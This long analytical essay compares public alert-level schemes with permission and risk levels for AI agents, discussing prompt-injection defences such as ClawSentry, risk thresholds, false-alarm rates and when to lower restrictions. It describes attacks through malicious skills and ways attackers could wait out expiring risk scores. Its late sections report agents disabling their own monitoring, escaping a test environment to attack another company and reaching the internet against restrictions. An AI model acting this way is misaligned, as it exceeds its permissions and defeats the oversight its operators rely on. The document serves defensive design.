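Lockdown Mode's restrictions don't depend on a model recognising an attack. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file or a stored page can still reach ChatGPT and make its answer wrong, but there are fewer ways for it to send data out. Some remain, especially through apps that an administrator has left on. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so turning it on makes developers no safer there. The developer Willison (2026) wrote that the design looked "really good", although OpenAI's announcement and help page give no test results.

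This response level isn't tied to a threat level, so nothing raises it when attacks become more common or lowers it when they stop. Users turn it on in their settings, and workplace administrators assign it to staff. Personal users can also turn it off for a single chat, which limits the burden but lets them remove the protection whenever it gets in the way. In a managed workplace, an owner has to remove the person from the restricted group to turn it off.

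OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time for certain features of ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser that involve network access, such as the setting that lets Codex use the internet. The label comes with an explanation of the risks but doesn't restrict the feature. Because it describes the feature rather than current conditions, it wouldn't change during a wave of attacks.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company will remove a label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It doesn't say what evidence would be sufficient, set a review date or give anyone outside the company a role in the decision. The American colour-coded alert also lacked criteria for choosing a level. A label that stays up too long does less damage than a national alert that does the same,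 but users may stop noticing it.

### Separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty

In October 2025, Fleming, Kundu and Kompella of Cisco proposed in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control* that an agent should need a person's approval if a task is too risky or the system's judgement is too uncertain. Their design is for tasks for which nobody has written rules. It is similar to the risk-adaptable access control that McGraw proposed for the American military.

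The agent first describes its goal. A second language model, the judge, then lists the permissions the task requires and looks up a risk score for each tool. The task's overall risk is the highest of those scores. The judge also estimates its uncertainty from 0 to 1, for example by drawing up the list several times and measuring how much the versions differ. The system asks a person if

risk > risk limit, or uncertainty > uncertainty limit

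Otherwise it issues a temporary pass that covers only the listed permissions.

Fleming and colleagues give two examples, both with a risk limit of 8 out of 10 and an uncertainty limit of 0.6. In the first, a security agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and restoring the backup has a score of 7, so the task gets the higher score, 9.5. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75. The request goes to an analyst, and if the analyst approves it, the agent gets a pass that lasts about ten minutes. In the second, an agent wants to count the day's sales leads and post the total to a staff channel. The risk is 3 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the task automatically.

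Both limits lead to the same decision in each example, so neither example shows why the system needs two. A routine firewall change would show this better if its risk were still 9.5 but the judge's uncertainty were only 0.05. Averaging the two on a common scale would give 0.5, and the judge's confidence would hide the danger. With separate limits, the change would still go to a person.

Taking the highest score can also miss risks that come from combining actions. Reading sales leads is fairly safe, and so is posting to a staff channel, but an agent that can do both can leak the leads to everyone in the channel. The combined task still scores only 3 because neither action scores higher on its own.

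The design is also not yet an alert scale, because each tool's risk score stays the same during an attack. Fleming and colleagues leave live score updates for future work. They also suggest storing earlier approvals to save time, but if scores could change, an approval stored in a quiet week could let a task through during an attack. They ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether a judge's stated uncertainty would help predict its mistakes.

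### Session risk that expires

*OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) describes a security layer for agents that is closer to a public alert system. The layer adds up suspicious signals over a session and responds in three steps. Above a low threshold, it adds a warning to the text that the agent reads. Above a higher one, it blocks risky tools, and above the highest, it stops the agent from starting further agents. Each signal has a time limit, so the risk level falls if no new signals arrive. The software can also save the level so restarting the system doesn't clear it.

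*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system from August 2026 that checks an agent's actions from outside the agent. It mainly guards against malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. The system reviews each package before its first use. After that, fixed rules check every action, a language model checks the doubtful ones, and a third check covers the few still unclear.

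The fixed rules calculate a score with these settings in the tests:

base = 0.40 × danger of the action + 0.25 × session risk + 0.15 × distrust of the agent

score = base × (1 + 0.70 × signs of injection / 3)

Scores count as medium from 0.5, high from 1.2 and critical from 1.8. In a quiet session, an action with a danger of 2, no distrust and no signs of injection scores 0.8, which is medium. If recent high-risk actions have raised the session risk to 2, the same action scores 1.3, which is high. In the tests, those earlier actions stopped counting after 300 seconds, so the action would then score 0.8 again. The score helps decide how closely to review an action, and fixed rules can override it.

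An attacker could wait five minutes for the session risk to fall. To counter this, ClawSentry keeps a separate record of the actions it has refused during the session. If the agent tries to achieve the same result with a different command or tool, it can recognise the attempt and send it for closer review.

ClawSentry's second check can freely raise the risk assigned by the fixed rules. It can lower that risk only with a separately validated clearance for the particular action, and it can't override the most serious findings. If the language model fails to respond, the earlier decision stands. Shihab and colleagues' simulated policy also let authority fall faster than it could rise, but ClawSentry's clearance doesn't carry over to the next action.

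Wang and colleagues tried the system with five combinations of agent software and model. In one test, they hid malicious instructions in 139 otherwise legitimate tasks.

| Agent software and model | Attacks that succeeded without ClawSentry | With it | Tasks completed without ClawSentry | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 2.6% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 39.9% | 8.4% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
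| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 53.9% | 14.3% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 37.6% | 10.9% | 83.3% | 69.5% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 27.7% | 6.8% | 79.2% | 64.4% |

ClawSentry barely reduced task completion in the first row, which Wang and colleagues put in their summary, but the last two agents completed about 14 and 15 percentage points fewer tasks with it. On a second set of 155 attacks, it cut the success rate from 34–50% to 9–15%. The loss in task completion was much smaller on 58 tasks with harmless skills, where agents that had completed everything without ClawSentry completed 98.7% with it.

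These are large reductions, but nobody wrote the attacks with ClawSentry's rules in mind, and a real attacker could study those rules because the software is public. Removing the package review raised the success rate of attacks from 12.7% to 23.7%, and removing the record of refused actions raised it to 19.3%, but the tests don't isolate the parts that resemble an alert scale. Wang and colleagues did not try a longer or shorter expiry, or let the second check lower risk freely, so there is no evidence that 300 seconds is the right period or that the clearance rule helps.

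Another of their experiments compared ways of responding to a suspicious package, with up to 60 cases for each. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of cases when the system blocked the package and in 24.6% when it only gave a warning. The agent may already have read the malicious instructions by the time it sees the warning. Like people, agents can fail to act on warnings, which is a reason to doubt the first step in *OpenClaw PRISM*'s scale.

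### When nearly every flag is false

A system that raises an agent's alert level has to detect hostile actions among a much larger number of harmless ones. Suppose a company has 100 agents that each carry out 1,000 actions a day. Of these 100,000 actions, 10 are hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

real flags = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false flags = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

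share of flags that are real = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Although the detector sounds accurate, fewer than one flag in 100 is real, a false alarm ratio of about 99%. Even with the same 90% detection rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier, only about 2% of flags would be real. For half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

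Now suppose that every flag raises a single alert level for the whole company, and the level falls after five minutes without another flag. If the flags arrive at random around the clock, one comes every 86 seconds on average. The chance that any given five minutes contains no flag is:

e^(−300/86) ≈ 3%

The level would therefore be raised about 97% of the time, almost always because of false alarms. Even if each increase expired after five minutes, new flags would soon raise the level again. Staff would learn nothing from the level, and any restrictions attached to it would be almost permanent.

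If each agent had its own level instead, it would receive about ten flags a day and spend about 50 minutes under restriction. That is much more manageable, although most of those interruptions would still be unnecessary. Without expiry, someone would have to clear about 1,000 flags a day. At one minute each, that is nearly 17 hours of work, and whoever does it will probably start dismissing flags without reading them.

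Tests can hide this problem because attacks usually make up a far larger share of test cases than of ordinary work. Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry's package review on 48 malicious packages and 53 harmless ones. With one of the two models they tried, it caught 43 of the malicious packages and wrongly blocked three harmless ones, so 93% of the packages it blocked were malicious. If only one package in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 2% of blocked packages were malicious.

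A second check can make flags much more reliable. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 1,009 flagged actions, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about eight hostile actions and ten harmless ones. Around 45% of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the two checks together would miss about two hostile actions instead of one. In practice, two models may make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Still, this is a good argument for sending doubtful actions to a further check before restricting the agent.

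A single flag still raises the chance that an action is hostile about ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. That justifies a second automatic check, which takes moments, but rarely justifies shutting down an agent that people depend on. If the action could do irreversible damage, however, even a 0.9% chance may be too high.

### Who may change the level

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent must not be able to change its own permission level, because the same kind of misreading could lead it to loosen that level without any attacker involved.

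Besides hiding the setting from the agent, a company has to prevent the agent from changing it. In Entra, for example, that would mean keeping agents out of the administrator roles that can clear a rating or edit the access policy. ClawSentry accepts extra permissions only through channels reserved for the operator, so text planted by an attacker can't grant them. The models that review the agent's actions can read files but can't change anything, so an attacker who fools one can't use it as a second agent.

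The agent can also influence the level by shaping the evidence. Fleming and colleagues' judge relies partly on the agent's description of its goal, and they acknowledge that a malicious agent could word that description to get more access. Claude Code's classifier avoids one version of this problem because it never sees the agent's explanations.

An agent that finds a suspicious message can more safely report it and let a person or a separate program set its permission level than tighten its own restrictions. If agents could restrict themselves, an attacker could send such messages to stop the company's agents from working. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly feared that excessive countermeasures would achieve an enemy's aims for it.

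## How many levels are useful and what each should say

Most public alert schemes have five levels, but few have used all five. The table compares the main schemes with three agent designs.

| Scheme | Levels offered | Levels used | What a level measures | Who must act | Action it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism colours | 5 | 2 for most Americans | Likelihood and gravity of an attack, combined | Federal agencies, cities, companies | None agreed in advance |
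| UK terrorism threat level, since 2006 | 5 | 3 | Likelihood of an attack anywhere in the country | Police, businesses, venues | One of three response levels |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | 5, plus "no alert" | 4 | Unrest, and how soon an eruption is possible | Officials, commanders, residents | Evacuation, loosely tied to the level |
| North American avalanche scale | 5 | 5, but Extreme very rarely | Size and likelihood of avalanches | Skiers | Travel advice |
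| US tornado warning | 2 (warning or none) | 2 | Whether a tornado is imminent or has formed | Residents | Take shelter |
| US military networks, 2006 rules | 5 | At least 2 | Readiness of the network | Administrators | Check and clean machines at set intervals |
| Claude Code permission modes | 6 | No full figures | What the agent may do without asking | The user chooses and the software enforces | Allow, ask or refuse |
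| Microsoft's agent risk rating | 3 | No figures | Confidence that an attacker controls the agent | An administrator sets the policy and the software enforces it | Block at High under the standard policy |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | 2 (on or off) | No figures | Which features can reach the network | The user or an administrator | Cut most network access |

The number of levels in an alert system explains little by itself about whether people respond. Many people act on tornado alerts, which have only two levels, while some local officials soon stopped responding to the American terrorism scale, which had five.

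### Why counting information misleads

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers one way to judge a scale. It measures how hard a message is to guess. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each level applies on a share *p* of days, the average information in one day's level is:

information = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose a five-level scale is at yellow on 90% of days and at orange on the other 10%:

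−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Five levels can carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, when each applies on a fifth of days. By this measure the scale wastes about 80% of its capacity.

Applied to the real records, the formula gives about 1.8 bits for Canadian avalanche ratings, 1.0 for the British terrorism level and 0.2 for the American colours, counting only national alerts. These figures don't measure usefulness, even though the ranking looks sensible. By the same formula, a coin tossed every morning carries one bit a day and a fire alarm that sounds on one day in 1,000 carries about 0.01, although only the alarm can save lives.

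The formula measures how unpredictable the level is and leaves out what people gain by knowing it. A better estimate of a level's worth is:

value = share of days at that level × gain from acting differently on those days

If leaving the building at once prevents $1 million in harm, the fire alarm is worth about $1,000 a day, even though it is almost always silent.

The two measures differ widely in the British record. Nearly all of its one bit of information comes from the distinction between Substantial and Severe, which call for the same response from businesses. If the government merged those two levels, the scale would carry only about 0.02 bits, but it would still distinguish the 13 days at Critical, when the response did change.

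A five-level system designed to convey as much information as possible would also do harm, because each level would have to apply equally often. A company would then shut down its agents on 73 days a year, whether or not anyone was attacking them.

### Whether anyone acts differently

A more useful test is to ask who does something different at each level. If everyone does the same thing at two levels, the authority should merge them.

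Pinatubo's scale passes this test, because thousands of people moved at level 3 and thousands more by level 5. Britain's five threat levels give a concert hall only three different responses, since Low and Moderate also share one. The Pentagon's current network scale gives all functions priority at both level 5 and level 4, so some other difference has to justify keeping both. On the avalanche scale, most skiers stay at home at both High and Extreme, but an official who protects a village might not evacuate it until Extreme. The test therefore has to consider the responses of everyone who uses the scale.

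Preparation counts as an action too. A level can be useful if it leads a hospital to call in extra staff or an administrator to check that backups work, provided someone is responsible for doing it.

A Shanghai hospital has unusually large numbers on what happens when levels require different actions. Its software checks prescriptions and assigns each doubtful one a level based on what the doctor must do next. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the flagged prescriptions from 2024 never went out.

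| Level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the required action may not explain the whole difference. Doctors may have ignored many reminders because they disagreed with them. But reminders made up 42% of all flags and stopped almost nothing. The hospital could drop that level with little loss, or add a required action to it.

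An older comparison of two American hospitals points the same way. Both used the same service to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but only one sorted the warnings by severity. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, doctors there accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The 100% figure suggests that the software may have required doctors to accept these warnings. If so, that requirement could explain the result better than the severity label does.

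### Experiments with two to five levels

Laboratory studies can hold the danger constant and change only the number of levels. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. While doing arithmetic to order supplies, the students decided whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged. They had no other evidence about the containers, and they lost as many points for repairing a good one as for ignoring a bad one.

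Each of the three alarms flagged 68 out of 100 containers and showed green for the rest. They differed only in how finely they graded the flags.

| Alarm | Signal | Share of signals that were correct | Signals the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
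| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

These averages imply about 35 wrong decisions on flagged containers with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. The differences in total errors were statistically significant.

However, a perfect player would have made about 17 mistakes with either three or four levels. The best policy was to repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty, which meant acting on red and ignoring yellow. An amber container was as likely to be faulty as not, so repairing it made no difference on average. The fourth level helped students because they stopped wasting repairs on yellow signals and repaired on amber instead.

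Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had reduced four levels to two, treating red and amber as "repair" and yellow and green as "leave alone". If so, a two-level alarm that sounded only for stronger evidence should work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (2020). Both the stricter two-level alarm and the four-level alarm helped people tell real faults from false ones better than the original two-level alarm did. People also missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more. Much of the four-level alarm's benefit had therefore come from a better threshold for acting.

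Adding more levels eventually stops helping. In *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015), 48 people made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but did no better with five than with four.

These experiments gave people only two choices for each container. More levels could be useful when people have more choices. For example, an agent's administrator might restrict outgoing messages, restrict all changes or shut the agent down, and each of these actions could have its own level.

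### Three ratings and one restriction

Microsoft rates agents on three levels, but its standard policy blocks only those rated High, so in practice the rating works as a two-level scale. Microsoft says in its general guidance that acting only at High causes less friction but might let an attacker keep using a compromised identity.

The policies Microsoft describes for agents block them from resources or from other agents, with no middle response between allowing and blocking access. This is partly because agents, unlike employees, can't confirm their identity or change a password.

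A company could make a Medium rating useful by blocking medium-risk agents from the payment system but not from the staff directory, or by requiring an administrator to investigate every Medium rating within a day. If it does neither, the rating may help someone searching the logs later, but the company should not show it to staff as an alert level.

The session scale in *OpenClaw PRISM* does better on paper because each threshold triggers a different response.

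### When a middle level helps

There is a good argument for having more than two levels. If the only way to raise the alert is to shut everything down, an administrator will wait until the danger is obvious. A smaller restriction would be easier to justify earlier.

Suppose an attack on a company's agents would cost $100,000. Blocking all the agents would prevent the loss but cost $10,000 a day in missed work. With no other option, the administrator should block them only when the chance of an attack that day exceeds 10%. Now add a middle level that stops agents from sending anything outside the company. It costs $1,000 a day and prevents 70% of the loss. The new thresholds are:

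middle level rather than none: p × $70,000 > $1,000, so p > 1.4%

full block rather than middle level: p × $30,000 > $9,000, so p > 30%

At a 5% chance of attack, the two-level company does nothing and expects to lose $5,000. The three-level company pays $1,000 for the restriction and expects to lose another $1,500, which is half as much in total. It also doesn't shut down fully until the danger is much greater.

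The middle level has to remove more risk per dollar than the full block does. If it prevented only 10% of the loss for the same $1,000, both thresholds would be 10% and the extra level would be useless. The people setting the level also need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. Avalanche forecasters often can't separate neighbouring levels, even though they inspect the snow in person.

For *COVID-19 alert level systems*, Rohan, Bochner and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior officials from eight places, none of which had formally evaluated its scheme. Singapore's officials hesitated to move from orange to red because they feared alarming the public. Changing the gap between levels would have fixed only part of the problem, because the scheme also did not account for vaccines or hospital capacity. It stayed at orange for over two years.

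New Zealand tried a half-step, level 2.5, and abandoned it. An official recalled confusion among the public and businesses, and "a sense of outrage from some people". Everyone had to learn another set of rules, some of which already seemed illogical, such as the same limits for outdoor and indoor events. Rohan and colleagues advise against too many levels.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a simulator study in which distracted drivers trusted graded warnings more than all-or-nothing ones and responded wrongly to fewer unnecessary warnings. Braking behind another car, as these drivers did, is a much simpler decision than following a country's pandemic rules. Finer steps are most promising when people can respond without memorising what each one means, such as when software applies the restrictions.

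### The six pandemic phases

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had six phases for pandemic influenza, which measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. WHO declared swine flu a pandemic on 11 June 2009. Sowetan (2013) reported that governments had prepared for something far worse and were left with millions of unused vaccine doses.

An independent committee reviewed the response in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). It called the phase structure "needlessly complex" because it had "more stages than differentiated responses". The committee thought the phases were more useful for planning than for managing an outbreak, and suggested reducing them to three: baseline, alert and pandemic.

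Fewer phases would not have solved the other problem, which was that the phases were based only on spread, not severity. Some vaccine contracts took effect at phase 6, so spread alone triggered purchases whose value depended on severity. One of WHO's web pages added to the confusion by describing pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which was not part of the official definition. The committee wanted WHO to keep the official definition but measure severity separately and state how uncertain the estimate was.

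WHO simplified its pandemic phases in 2013 and gave countries more freedom over how to respond, according to KFF's *WHO Publishes New Plan On How To Alert The World* (2013). *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) lists four phases in WHO's later guidance: the period between pandemics, alert, pandemic and transition.

After COVID-19, WHO's members considered adding an alert below its formal international emergency, but in 2024 they rejected it and added a higher level, "pandemic emergency". Zhang and Guo defend the decision, arguing that a lower alert would not have persuaded governments to provide money earlier. They cite a review finding that most countries greatly increased their COVID-19 response only after WHO used the word "pandemic" in March 2020, although it had declared a formal emergency in January. The virus was also spreading quickly by March, so the word may not fully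 explain the increase.

### When the software obeys

The main doubt about comparing public alerts with agent permissions was that software does not need persuading to follow a rule. This is an advantage, but only for the actions a rule covers. Anthropic warns, for example, that Claude Code's agent can run shell commands in forms that a deny rule doesn't match when it calls its tools from a program it has written.

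The compliance problem moves to the people who set, approve and bypass the levels. Microsoft's software won't block a risky agent until someone turns on a policy. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with nearly all checks off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with permission requests was pushing its engineers towards bypassing them. Much like a police chief who could not keep paying overtime, those engineers were finding the precaution too burdensome to keep up.

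Even a strict block leaves people some choice. Claude Code's classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, but a user can leave auto mode or run the command personally. At the Shanghai hospital, about 97% of flagged prescriptions went out if the doctor had recorded a reason. Pharmacists who were online could review those reasons, but a prescription went ahead if they did not answer within 30 seconds. Claude Code has a safer default for dangerous deletions, which it refuses if nobody answers before the countdown ends.

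Agreeing on actions in advance matters even more for software, because an access policy does nothing at a level for which nobody has written a rule, whereas a police force can improvise when the colour changes. The burden of each level matters because users will look for a way round it. False alarms still matter, since they can lead users to bypass the checks and administrators to leave a policy switched off. Administrators also face the paradox that Shapiro and Cohen described, because a restriction that prevented an attack can look unnecessary.

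Approvals can be vague, just as warnings can. In auto mode, saying "you can force-push" does not clear a block on overwriting shared code. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. This makes it harder to approve something by habit, but it also takes more effort.

Other lessons from public alerts matter much less for agents. A program can reliably distinguish many levels, so it can calculate risk on a 100-point scale and apply dozens of small restrictions. Only the levels that people have to choose or remember need to be few. An administrator also doesn't have to reveal secret evidence to make an agent comply, whereas the American government had to convince mayors. Users may still deserve an explanation, since they are more likely to tolerate a restriction if they know the reason for it.

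What people see should include the danger, the restriction and anything they need to do. A company whose agents read outside mail might use these three levels:

| Level | What staff are told about the danger | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No known attack on our agents | Applies ordinary permissions | Work as usual |
| Restricted | Hostile messages are reaching our mail agents; about a 5% chance of a data leak today | Stops mail agents from sending anything outside the company | Staff send urgent replies themselves |
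| Stopped | An attacker probably controls one of our agents | Cuts off that agent | The administrator investigates and the agent's owner takes over its work |

The 5% figure is hypothetical, and a company without enough evidence for a number should say so. The level names describe the restriction, so nobody has to remember whether "high" means more danger or more freedom.

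## Why levels stay high and how to bring them down

Some alert levels stay high because people have forgotten them. Others stay high because the person who can lower them would take the blame for an attack and suffers little from waiting. A simple model shows how long that person will wait.

### Who pays and who takes the blame

Suppose an alert costs C a day and would prevent a loss L that has a probability p each day. As with salting a road before a frost, the precaution is worthwhile while:

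p × L > C, or p > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 1,000, the alert should end when p falls below 0.001, or one chance in 1,000 per day.

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, used this kind of cost-benefit analysis to decide when to evacuate people living near a volcano. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* applies it to Auckland, which stands on a volcanic field. The threshold there is 0.00826, which implies that the loss from staying is about 121 times the cost of leaving.

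The person who decides rarely bears the whole cost and the whole loss, and so will end the alert at a personal threshold:

personal threshold = (share of the cost / share of the loss) × C/L

| Who decides | Share of the cost | Share of the loss | Ends the alert when p falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears everything | All | All | 0.001 |
| An official who takes all the blame | A tenth | All | 0.0001 |
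| A developer whose mistakes mostly hurt others | All | A tenth | 0.01 |

Only the ratio of the two shares matters, so someone who bore a tenth of each would end the alert at the right time.

If p halves every ten days, it takes 10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33 days to fall to a tenth of its value, so the official ends the alert 33 days late and the developer ends it 33 days early. The official's extra 33 days cost 33 and prevent expected losses of about 13, a net loss of 20. The developer saves 33 but allows expected losses of about 130, a net loss of 97. Ending the alert early does almost five times as much damage because the danger is still high during the 33 days the developer cuts.

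A delay of 33 days is short compared with some real alerts. In the model, the delay grows much longer if the danger stops falling. Suppose p settles at 0.0005 because some background threat never goes away. The alert should have ended by then, but the official waits for p to fall to 0.0001, so the alert continues indefinitely.

Officials may delay lowering an alert because they fear blame. In *The War on the Unexpected*, Schneier describes how a police officer or flight attendant who wrongly dismisses a report of something suspicious could lose their career, while passing it on earns them praise and leaves others to deal with the consequences. An official who lowers an alert also can't count on the defence that an attack was unlikely. *A Policy Maker's Dilemma*, a study of how people judge counter-terrorism decisions, found that telling people how likely an attack had been didn't change how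 much they blamed officials afterwards (abstract quoted in Boing Boing, 2011).

A formal inquiry can be fairer. Parliament's committee did not condemn the decision to lower the British threat level in May 2005, even though the London bombings followed.

### Late endings and early ones

The record of public alerts partly fits the model. The American aviation alert lasted for years, and passengers and airlines bore much of the burden. In Britain, the government itself paid for the soldiers it deployed at Critical, and that level has always ended within days. But the police could also check the fears behind it, which may be another reason it ended quickly.

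British analysts' behaviour is harder to explain with the model. They have repeatedly lowered the national level even though they don't pay for the guards at a concert hall. Perhaps they value a reputation for accuracy, which an inflated level would damage. If so, an organisation can make levels less likely to stay high by giving the decision to people whose colleagues judge them on their forecasts.

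OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case for the developer's side of the model. In July, thousands of its agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In August it announced stronger isolation and monitoring but kept its largest planned training runs on hold (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped its most capable models again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

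The model predicts this for a company that pays for every idle day while outsiders suffer much of the harm. The same incentive should make such a company slow to tighten permissions. OpenAI conceded in its report on the July attack that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The case is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI accepted large burdens, including about 20% more computing for parts of its training, and it resumed the smaller work first. Its staff may have believed they had closed the gaps. An outsider can't tell from one company's experience whether an early return came from impatience or ignorance.

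Users of coding agents loosen permissions and rarely tighten them again, which also fits the incentive explanation. But developers whose own files are at risk bear much of the harm, so misjudging the danger probably explains as much as the incentive does. Some levels also stay in place without anyone weighing the consequences. Microsoft's medium risk ratings, for example, can linger because they inconvenience nobody. The remedy there is to make somebody responsible for them. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council, the American task force of 2009 agreed unanimously that any scheme with graded levels needed dedicated staff and written criteria.

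### Caution on purpose

Some delay in lowering the level is sensible. Estimates of danger vary from day to day, and with a single threshold the level would change every time the estimate crossed it. With each change, staff have to learn which rules apply, and they may stop paying attention.

An authority can avoid this by setting the threshold for lowering the alert below the one for raising it. In the example, it might raise the alert when p passes 0.002 and lower it only when p falls below 0.0005. Waiting for p to fall from 0.001 to 0.0005 takes ten days of restriction and prevents expected losses equivalent to about seven, so this margin wastes the equivalent of only three days. Waiting for the official's 0.0001 would waste 20. A modest margin therefore wastes little, and it protects against the more damaging mistake of lowering the alert too early.

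A waiting period, such as the one at Pinatubo, also requires time to pass before the level is lowered. Shihab and colleagues' simulated policy for agents combines a waiting period with a margin.

From outside, an official who keeps the level high out of caution may look the same as one who is stuck. The best way to tell them apart is to check what the authority wrote down when it raised the level. If it named the conditions for lowering the level, and lowers it when they are met, the delay was deliberate. If officials keep finding new reasons after the original one has gone, the level is stuck. A new reason can be genuine, but it should be strong enough to justify raising the alert from the baseline, the level that applies when nothing in particular is wrong.

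### What a quiet day proves

A waiting period is useful only if quiet days are evidence of safety. Suppose there is an even chance that a threat remains, and that a remaining threat would show itself at an average rate of 0.2 times a day, or about once every five days. After n quiet days:

P(threat remains) = 0.5 × e^(−0.2n) / (0.5 × e^(−0.2n) + 0.5)

This gives about 5% after 15 quiet days. The table compares that case with two less favourable ones. In one, the company's monitoring detects only a tenth of the signs. In the other, half of all attackers deliberately stay quiet.

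| Quiet days | Monitoring sees every sign | Monitoring sees a tenth | Half of attackers lie low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 48% | 41% |
| 10 | 12% | 45% | 36% |
| 15 | 5% | 43% | 34% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 35% | 33% |

Whether 5% is low enough depends on C/L, the daily cost of the alert divided by the loss. At 5%, the chance that the threat appears the next day is about 0.9%. Suppose the first sign of the threat would be the loss itself. If the loss is 1,000 times the daily cost of the alert, the alert should last until that chance falls below 0.1%, which takes about 26 quiet days. If the loss is about 100 times the daily cost, 15 days are enough. The 15-day limit proposed for American terrorism alerts would therefore be about right for some threats and too short for others.

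Epidemiologists have worked on this problem in practice. The World Health Organization recommends declaring an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period. *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much risk remained when the authorities declared the end of two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

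Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, had proposed a different rule, with a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient fell ill and then 90 days of closer surveillance. The last row of the table applies the 63-day wait to the dates that Hart and colleagues give.

| | Likati, 2017 | Équateur, 2020 |
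|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 8 | 130 |
| Risk of further cases when declared over | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Declaration at a 1% risk | 12 days sooner | 23 days sooner |
| Preliminary declaration under the 63-day rule | 11 days later | 4 days sooner |

Hart and colleagues found that the 42-day wait could have been shorter, but Djaafara and colleagues called it too short. Most of this apparent disagreement probably comes from unreported cases. Hart and colleagues' method leaves them out, while Djaafara and colleagues found that the result was very sensitive to them. If health workers miss many patients, a month without reported cases is much weaker evidence that the outbreak is over. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* makes the same objection to any fixed period, which doesn't account for how well people report cases.

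The same problem is worse for AI agents, because a restriction can remove the evidence. If a company cuts an agent off completely, a hostile instruction in the agent's memory can't produce visible signs, so the probability that the threat is still there stays at 50% however long the company waits. The company learns more if the agent keeps working while the software records and refuses any risky action the agent attempts.

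Attackers can also wait. If half of them lie low, the probability that an attacker is still present never falls below 33%, however many quiet days pass. A published timer helps them because they know when to come back. The company could vary the wait, but an attacker who can freely keep sending messages doesn't need to know the date. It is safer to restore permissions only after something an attacker can't bring about by waiting, such as a successful repair.

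### Rules for stepping down

| Rule | Works only if | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The danger has usually passed by the date, and someone is there to renew the restriction if it hasn't | The restriction lapses during an attack, or people renew it out of habit |
| Waiting period | A remaining threat would show itself | The attacker waits, or nobody is looking |
| Proof that the cause is fixed | People know the cause and can remove it | Another route stays open |
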